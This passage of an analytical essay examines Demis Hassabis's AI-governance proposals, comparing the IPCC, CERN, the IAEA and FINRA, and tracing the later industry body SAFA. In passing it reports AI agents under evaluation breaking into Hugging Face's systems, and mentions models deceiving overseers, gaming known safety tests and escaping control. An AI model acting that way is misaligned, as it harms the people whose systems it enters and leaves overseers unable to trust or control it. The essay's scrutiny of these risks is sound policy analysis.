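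By February 2025, Hassabis was citing climate change as a reason for pessimism about international agreement on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that such agreement seemed very difficult. "Just look at climate," he added. He said there seemed to be less cooperation than before, and "that doesn't bode well". He also said rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and he had no specific plan for getting them to agree.

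In a published commentary, the US law firm Foley & Lardner called the 2023 comparison a "message of alarm" and "hyperbole", and joked that Hassabis might be after a raise. The firm argued that superintelligent systems were only hypothetical and the feared outcomes "likely decades away". The first point was true, and Hassabis had not denied it. He had told the Guardian that current systems posed no risk, but that the next few generations might, once they had abilities such as planning and memory. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and in the summer of 2026 some broke into another company's computers during a test, so the estimate of decades looks much too long for at least the early forms of the problem.

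The firm also observed that nobody gave a warning when people began burning coal in the Industrial Revolution. The firm meant this as a contrast with AI, but the example is also a good reason to want early warnings.

### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, and they make no policy recommendations, as Live Science explains. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC has appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries. A report goes through these stages:

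1. Experts review the first draft. Anyone with relevant expertise can register to take part, according to the IPCC (2024).
2. Governments and experts review the second draft.
3. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on its short Summary for Policymakers.
4. Government delegates meet and approve the summary line by line. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole, without debating the text.

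IPCC authors have to give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). A reader who suspects that someone weakened a finding can look up who objected and what the authors replied.

Approval gives governments some ownership of the result, because a delegation that has agreed to each sentence can't easily dismiss the summary afterwards. But it also means that diplomats negotiate the wording of the part most people read. According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, once governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may change them only to make minor edits or to make them consistent with the summary. Scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence, but a change negotiated in the summary can end up in the chapters.

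It is also slow, with a full cycle taking six to seven years. Governments tried to agree on a workplan for the seventh assessment at a meeting in Peru in October 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) describes the discussions as "lengthy, difficult, and not always fruitful". Experts could first review a draft of the physical science volume between August and October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

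### How the IPCC describes uncertainty

The IPCC's rules for describing uncertainty are probably the part of its method most relevant to Hassabis. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two measures of uncertainty.

**Confidence** describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a confidence level, which ranges from very low to very high and is not a probability. They can assign high confidence when several independent lines of good evidence agree.

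**Likelihood** does stand for a probability, which may come from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and the ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Hassabis's "non-zero" matches none of these terms, because each of them rules out a large part of the scale and "non-zero" excludes only zero. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to make findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", which fairly describes the problem with "non-zero".

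They would support Hassabis on something else, however. If scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, authors shouldn't give even a level of confidence, let alone a probability. Nor should they use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. They should rate the evidence and the agreement, then explain what the outcome depends on and which indicators to watch. An IPCC author who shared Hassabis's view might write:

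*Limited evidence, low agreement. The outcome depends mainly on whether developers can detect deception in systems more capable than their overseers, and on whether competition leaves them time to try.*

That contains no number and is far more informative than "non-zero". Hassabis has said most of it himself, in different places.

Authors also have to pay special attention to outcomes that are unlikely but severe, because risk depends on both probability and consequences. When one event depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing each separately. Suppose researchers see a 10% chance that someone will build a system able to evade human control by 2050, and a 50% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is

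0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

People who heard only the 5% figure would not know that the risk would jump to 50% as soon as such a system existed. With both figures, they would know what to watch for, and governments could agree in advance how to respond if it appeared.

The IPCC's likelihood terms would be a poor choice for AI catastrophe. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. On the IPCC's scale that is "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason to stop worrying. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a hundred and one in a million, a ten-thousandfold difference. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range where the evidence allows one, and they mention research suggesting that people read likelihood terms differently depending on how bad the outcome is.

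Even the IPCC finds its rules for describing uncertainty hard to follow. According to Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics found that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and the IPCC had not updated them since 2010.

### Whether restraint is neutral

Sceptics have often accused climate scientists of alarmism. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past predictions with outcomes and concluded that scientists had more often erred the other way. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama", and their examples include the loss of ozone over the Arctic and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists had underestimated at least some of the main features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's volumes on physical science. They also noted less frequent overestimates.

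Other reviews also found underestimates. The French-language site Pieuvre reports that in 2008 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. found that the sea had risen faster than predicted in two of the IPCC's previous three reports. A 2009 synthesis of hundreds of climate studies found several subjects on which scientists had underestimated what would happen and none on which they had overestimated it.

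Brysse and colleagues suggest that the norms of science, including restraint, dispassion and moderation, are partly the cause. A scientist who distrusts dramatic results will ask for more evidence before reporting one. She avoids some false alarms, but she is also slower to report dramatic results that are true. In terms of the argument about inductive risk, she has treated a false alarm as a worse mistake than a late warning.

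The finding has limits. A pseudonymous writer for the website Skeptical Science summarised it with approval in January 2013, but eight months later the same writer defended the IPCC's record on temperature in *IPCC model global warming projections have done much better than you think* (dana1981, 2013). Scientists can be right about average temperature and too cautious about ice sheets, so nobody can correct an IPCC figure simply by raising it. A collection of underestimates also doesn't show how common underestimates are. To find out, someone would have to choose a set of predictions before checking how they turned out.

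Even so, the evidence is good enough to show that restraint is not automatically neutral. Suppose the real risk of some disaster is 9%. Many experts study it, and their private estimates average 9%, but each reports a third less to avoid seeming dramatic. The average of their reports will be 6%, whether ten people answer or ten thousand. A larger survey cancels out individual errors but not a habit that everyone shares. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn of a related problem, that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that members write down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

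A speaker can be calm without distorting the risk. Restraint does distort it when it lowers an estimate or determines which outcomes the speaker mentions. Hassabis's July 2026 essay is open to that suspicion because it describes the benefits of AI vividly and never mentions extinction. The least-drama finding also suggests that he may have learned as a scientist to tone things down, which would explain his manner even if the evidence were strong and he had no company to protect.

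It is much less clear whether AI experts as a group share the bias. Many of them work for companies that gain when their products sound powerful, and people who already fear catastrophe may be more likely to study it. Experts have at times underestimated AI's abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. But underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating how dangerous it is. Climate scientists learned about their bias by watching the ice melt, and nobody will be able to check forecasts of extinction that way.

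### What exists for AI

Two international bodies, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, now do part of the IPCC's job for AI, and neither recommends policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
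|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988 | AI Safety Summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | A team of over 30 | 40 appointed members |
| What governments do | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Full reports | Every six to seven years | January 2025 and February 2026 | Annual, after a preliminary report in July 2026 |
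| Scope | Climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |

The latest International AI Safety Report is the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. Bengio and colleagues drew on over 100 experts, who were far from unanimous. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had argued on opposite sides about evidence-based policy, both helped write it. Geoffrey Hinton was a senior adviser, and so was Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the 2023 survey on extinction. Google DeepMind and other companies reviewed a draft, and James Manyika was an informal reviewer. The writers decided which comments to accept, so Google could influence the text but not veto it.

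The list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. The United States opposed the UN panel more openly. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve until February 2029, as Minkara writes for the UN Information Center in Washington.

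Governments deliberately gave themselves less control over the UN's AI panel than they have over the IPCC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work primarily for large US ones. The resolution did not specify how the panel should set its own rules of procedure.

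The panel's independence lets it work quickly and bluntly, but it also gives governments less reason to feel bound by the findings. The preliminary report includes a notice that its contents do not imply endorsement by any government. Hassabis had wanted "a scientific and research agreement", and so far the agreement has been mostly among scientists.

Some of the wording used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a good model for anyone who wants to be measured without being vague. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident within months and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability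 to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that such systems would stay controllable.

The panel gave no probability, but it told readers what had happened, why it mattered and which conclusion they shouldn't draw from the uncertainty. Hassabis's description of the risk as "non-zero" lacks a similar explanation.

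Two days later, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in his own name. He said that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He evidently saw no conflict between chairing a careful assessment and giving an urgent warning. An institution can limit itself to what 40 people will sign while its members say more as individuals, and Hassabis could do the same.

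Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI with hardly any reference to the people who design and train it. He thinks this attempt at neutral language is itself political, because governments that adopt the definition may overlook who is responsible. His criticism of the definition is fair, but elsewhere the panel blames design and deployment decisions for much of the harm and observes that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

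### Where the analogy fails

Climate scientists have measurements and a widely accepted theory to work from, while AI researchers have nothing comparable for loss of control. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and scientists have kept a detailed record of it since 1958. They have understood since the nineteenth century why the gas traps heat. They still argue about how fast the ice will melt, but nearly all of them accept the same underlying theory.

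Much of the evidence about AI also belongs to the companies that build it, as if oil companies owned most of the temperature data used in climate science. The UN panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

AI progresses too quickly for a long assessment cycle to be useful. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow 3.3- to 8-fold in a year and more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle, so even an annual report would soon be out of date. Both AI bodies try to keep up by publishing shorter papers between their main reports. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*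 came out in November 2025. The UN panel followed its brief on the Hugging Face incident with one on how countries can build AI capacity, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel can publish these briefs quickly because they get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

In one respect AI may be easier to deal with than climate change. Greenhouse gases come from almost every industry in every country, while a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Of the 107 notable models that the panel counts for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 and those in China 35. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover 88% of the models, though one of the two voted against even having a scientific panel. No two governments could cover that share of emissions, so the failure of climate cooperation is weaker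 evidence about AI than Hassabis suggested in Paris.

Better procedures also can't fix one problem with the method Hassabis recommended in 2023, which is that scientists who assess published research can't assess what companies haven't published. The UN panel has the same problem, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. The testing body Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would solve part of it, because its staff would examine the models themselves.

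## From CERN and the IAEA to a body modelled on a financial regulator

Hassabis meant an IPCC for AI to be the first of several institutions. In the same 2023 interview, International Business Times reported, he said he would love to see an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for AI safety research. He also wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, to audit AI systems one day.

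He returned to both ideas in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. He called for "a kind of CERN for AGI", an international collaboration on frontier research that would try to make AGI as safe as possible. A body like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. He also wanted something like a technical United Nations, where many countries would have a say in how people use the systems.

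Researchers at a CERN for AI safety would study safety while companies went on building AI. At a CERN for AGI, the 2025 version of the idea, researchers would work on the most advanced systems. If the leading companies joined, they would have much less reason to race each other. This version is more ambitious, and it would be much harder to get companies and governments to accept it.

In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The essay mentions neither CERN nor the IAEA.

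### What CERN and the IAEA can and cannot do

Researchers at Google DeepMind had studied such institutions before Hassabis spoke to the Guardian. In July 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They described four bodies that governments might create and asked what could go wrong with each:

| Institution | What it would do | Closest existing models | Main obstacles |
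|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | IPCC | The science is young, and politics could distort the findings |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries meet them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency | AI changes quickly, and rival states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Sharing AI could also spread dangerous abilities |
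| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models | CERN | It could draw safety researchers away from companies, which may refuse access to their models |

Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model for safety research, as Hassabis did in 2023. His later CERN for AGI combines that safety research with some of the Collaborative's work, so it would face the obstacles to both.

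CERN's member states, now about 25, pay for it roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. This openness helped countries that had recently been at war work together, but it would be a serious problem for a laboratory building AGI. If its scientists published a way to make models more capable, anyone with enough computing power could use it. Keeping it secret would require vetted staff, strong security and an agreement about which governments could see what. Even CERN, with no military secrets to protect, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

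CERN also has no authority over anyone else's experiments. It leads its field partly because no company wants to build a 27-kilometre particle collider. Companies do want to build AI, and Alphabet alone had capital expenditures of about $90 billion in 2025, while CERN's annual budget is under $2 billion. A CERN for AGI would therefore need either the companies' consent or far more public money than CERN has ever had.

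The publicly funded proposals are European and much more modest. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres and likened the scheme to a CERN for AI. That November it launched a pilot of RAISE, a programme that pools computing power, data and researchers for scientific uses of AI. Both could help European scientists and companies catch up, but they would not end the race that worries Hassabis, because they would not bring American and Chinese developers into one project.

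The IAEA has inspection powers that CERN lacks, but they depend on treaties. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it cannot enter a site by force. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

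The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only voluntarily, and only at sites they choose. Exempting the leading countries in the same way would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty, because the United States and China build most of the advanced models.

Nuclear material is also easier to track than AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they try to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms, enough for one bomb. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that developers use to train large models, but they would still need to find out how people were using them.

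### How CERN handled a claim of catastrophe

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, critics feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, four of them from its own staff, to review the danger.

Their main argument relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider could produce. The reviewers estimated that these collisions had already amounted to about 100,000 complete collider programmes without destroying the planet.

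This argument had a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates moves at almost the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could make a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see very old ones that no black hole has destroyed. CERN's reviewers concluded that there was no basis for concern, and a committee of outside physicists agreed.

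This was a good safety argument, but how confident should it have made people? Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took up that problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the figure assumes that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*),

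where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true.

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is one in 10,000. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the advertised risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make hardly any difference.

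Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction.

The formula's weak point is that somebody has to guess P(*X*|not *A*), and a large enough guess could make any experiment look reckless. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, just as a flawed proof that elephants can't fly doesn't make flying elephants likely. Ord and colleagues did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

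The formula is more worrying for AI, though. Physicists had billions of years of natural collisions to learn from, but there is no natural record of what happens when a system more capable than people is built. Suppose a company's safety case puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at one in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the case is unsound, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 0.1%, again a hundred times the official figure. A second safety case with its own 10% chance of being unsound would cut the total to about 0.01%, but only if the two could not fail for the same reason. They could if, for example, both assumed that the model's written reasoning was honest and it turned out not to be.

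CERN's public statements also show how reassurance can go too far. Elizabeth Kolbert reported in The New Yorker in 2007 that CERN officials had been told to say that the probability of the collider destroying the world was zero, not that it was very small. The physicists had good reason to be reassuring, but no argument could establish that the probability was exactly zero. Hassabis's description of AI risk as "non-zero" is more honest, though listeners learn far less about AI from it than they learned about the collider from "zero".

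CERN also judged the safety of its own machine, and no outside regulator had to approve the result. So a CERN for AGI would not by itself stop developers from judging the safety of their own systems. Hassabis was right to say in 2025 that it would also need an inspector.

### The standards body of July 2026

The 2026 proposal is mainly about inspection. Hassabis was not the first to suggest FINRA as the model. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recounts proposing a similar regulator in April and says that Google adopted the structure in June under the name "FARO". The central idea of the July essay was already Google's position, although Axios called the essay a "personal manifesto".

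FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA by reviewing its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions (Cato Institute, 2026). The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join FINRA.

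Hassabis wants a similar arrangement for frontier AI, which would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is involved.
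4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weaknesses that come to light.
5. Once the tests prove effective, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. For AI agents, testers would look for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check that developers put watermarks on AI-generated images and that people can read a model's reasoning. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months at first and replace any that had become too easy.

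At first the body would consult the companies when designing its tests. Later it would write "held-out" tests and keep them secret from the companies, because a company that knows the questions can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on those in particular. For example, a model might refuse 990 out of 1,000 dangerous requests that its developers had trained it on, but only 700 out of 1,000 new ones. Only the second result is much use for predicting how it would respond to a real criminal.

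Hassabis thinks industry should provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and have to compete for talented staff. He told Axios that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, and he suggested winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The essay also proposes places for representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to run.

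The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, while less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. This keeps the burden off small developers, but it relies on general ability being a good guide to danger. A small model trained specifically on virology might fall below the thresholds and still be worth testing.

Hassabis describes the plan's strongest power in half a sentence. If the situation were serious enough, he writes, the body could tighten its approach, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary. Semafor reported the proposal as a call for a potential "mandated pause". That is stronger than what he wrote, since companies can coordinate a slowdown without being ordered to, and a slowdown need not be a pause.

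### Whether Hassabis has explained the change

Hassabis has not directly explained why he switched from CERN and the IAEA to FINRA as his model, either in the essay or in the interview Axios published with it, but he has given most of the parts of an explanation elsewhere.

He had said in Paris that international agreement looked very difficult, and at Stanford that chatbots had overtaken his plan for a CERN-like project. By July he thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and he told Axios that he wanted a working body within months. Governments could not negotiate a treaty in that time, let alone build a laboratory. The United States could set up a domestic body much sooner, and the essay presents it as "a strong starting point" for shared international standards.

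Washington also had a recent reason to act. In June the US government had used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A standing body with known rules would help both companies that feared the same treatment and people worried about catastrophe.

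This is a reasonable case for starting with a body like FINRA, but it would do only some of an IAEA's work, and in only one country. The essay offers no substitute for the CERN for AGI he had also wanted, which was the proposal that dealt most directly with the race. Companies under a FINRA-like body would still compete to build AGI first, with a brief pause near the end for testing.

Hassabis asked for less as he came to think AGI was close. If he had considered only the size of the danger, he would probably have asked for more. The change makes more sense if he also considered what the US government would accept, and he had spent months sounding out its officials before he published. That doesn't make the proposal insincere, since a modest body is more useful than an ideal one that never gets created. But readers can't tell from the essay whether he thinks a FINRA for AI is enough or only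 the most he can get.

### Endorsements and objections

Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, quickly welcomed the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was pleased to see a framework for outside testing. Peers wrote in The Information that most admirers had called the idea "thoughtful", but that "those accolades won't get us far". None of them had promised to fund the body or obey it.

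The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compared plans that the heads of the three leading laboratories, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, had published within five weeks of each other. It found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about how much power to give Washington. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

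Many of the objections concern industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, so an agency that gave honest low ratings could lose business. The comparison is slightly unfair to Hassabis, because a bank could switch to a more generous agency, whereas AI companies would face a single body. But a body funded by the companies still has reason to keep them happy, and its staff may hope to work for them later.

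FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, and Hassabis proposes something similar. The Council's contributors, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the US standards agency, think this may not be enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time. They would instead let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but allow only neutral sources to fund the people who define "safe". This seems a better safeguard than a public majority on the board, since it limits the companies' influence over the standards even if some board members are weak.

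*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a rival plan, goes further. It would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, much as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

Such examiners would also address a second weakness in Hassabis's plan, which covers models only when a company is about to release them. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked whether a company could escape oversight by never releasing a model and using it only to build more powerful ones. As the essay stands, a company apparently could. Even a model headed for release might be used inside the company for six months, and the body would see it only in the last month.

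The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cause harm before a public release, since OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. Google's own safety framework already covers some risky internal uses, so it is odd that Hassabis left them out of his proposal.

Nate Soares complained that the body would evaluate whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This is partly wrong, because once the tests became compulsory, a model that failed could not go on the US market, and the slowdown is a plan of sorts. But during the voluntary stage, a company could still release a model that had failed. The essay also doesn't say what should happen to a failed model. The company might delete it, lock it away or keep using it in-house, where a model that was dangerous because it deceived its overseers could still do harm.

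Aaron Scher doubted that the body could enforce a slowdown or check that companies were complying. American competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Companies would probably face less legal risk if a federal agency supervised the agreement than if they made it privately.

Hassabis himself raised the problem of open models. He told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber abilities, and much graver biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. The body he proposes could bar such a model from the US market, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. To prevent such downloads, it would need the cooperation of countries where developers publish open models, especially China. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that even allies would accept an industry-funded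 American body as the judge of international standards.

Others thought Hassabis was asking for too much. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, argued that existing laws were enough. In September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's exemption for less capable models partly addresses Gomez's objection. But a smaller company that hoped to reach the frontier would still be subject to thresholds and tests that its larger rivals had helped design.

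### From a federal body to a private one

Hassabis briefly seemed likely to get what he wanted. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop the plan. Kahn (2026) wrote on 21 July that momentum seemed to be building. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reported that Hassabis, having given up the daily running of Google DeepMind, used the change in August to press for independent oversight.

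The administration circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

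Some supporters of oversight did not regret this. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argued that AI companies needed independent standards and auditors, but that a regulator controlled by the White House would be the wrong way to provide them.

The three companies had already been talking about a body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before Amodei called for slower development in September. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. By the end of the month they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

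SAFA keeps FINRA as its model, but as 李 and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describe it, it differs a great deal from the July plan:

| | Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in late September |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Testing before release | The body runs tests with government laboratories | Supports outside testing; undecided whether it will run its own |
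| Enforcement | Models eventually have to pass to enter the US market | Not set out |
| Coverage | All frontier models, open or closed | Meta and many open-model developers not expected in the first round |
| Other work | Possible coordinated slowdown | Rules for reporting incidents, certification of auditors |
| Start | Ideally before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

Testing is in doubt partly because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of it. Members of the working group disagreed about how to divide the work, and some thought the government centre had too few resources to keep up. The group was also considering well-known people to lead SAFA, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

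The White House settled for promises from AI companies instead of a regulator. At the end of September, Google and five other companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review each company's progress. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a regulator, also signed. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

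The agreement kept the United States on self-regulation, without the federally supervised body Hassabis had proposed. His careful approach had won over his rivals and interested the Treasury, but had not overcome opposition from Meta and Nvidia. It is unclear whether a more alarming essay would have done better, since Trump dismissed the stronger warnings of September as "hoaxes".

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in July that a FINRA for AI would still need an equivalent of the SEC, and SAFA would start without one. A broker that leaves FINRA can no longer sell securities to the public. But a laboratory that dislikes SAFA's verdict on a model could leave and release the model anyway, unless Congress or the companies' customers make membership a condition of doing business.

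## Whether his words follow the evidence, on benefits as well as dangers

Hassabis wants a standards body to judge AI models by evidence, and people can judge his own statements the same way. If evidence alone explains his restraint, he should be as careful about benefits as about dangers, and his warnings should have grown stronger as the evidence did.

### Disease, abundance and the galaxy

His claims about disease have the best support, since AlphaFold already gives biologists protein structures that could once take years to work out. At Davos in January 2026 he said that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs were trying to "solve all disease", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, quotes him in May describing a narrower goal, a technology that cures "hundreds of diseases".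 Hassabis reasonably presented both as aims.

He also had a nearer goal that people can check. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he hoped to have cancer drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. But roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach patients. At that rate, a company would have to test about 2,000 drugs to cure 200 diseases with one drug each. AI may well improve the odds, but nobody will know by how much until many drugs developed with AI have finished their trials.

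Hassabis hedges his predictions of abundance more on some occasions than on others. According to TelecomLive's *AGI should lead to fresh understanding of how the world works*, he told the Economic Times at Davos that if AGI advanced science as he hoped, "I think we'll be in a world of radical abundance". On stage that week, he said only that "we may be in a post-scarcity world" and doubted that institutions were ready to share the wealth. In his July essay, he wrote that people "could even" reach a point where resources no longer limit progress.

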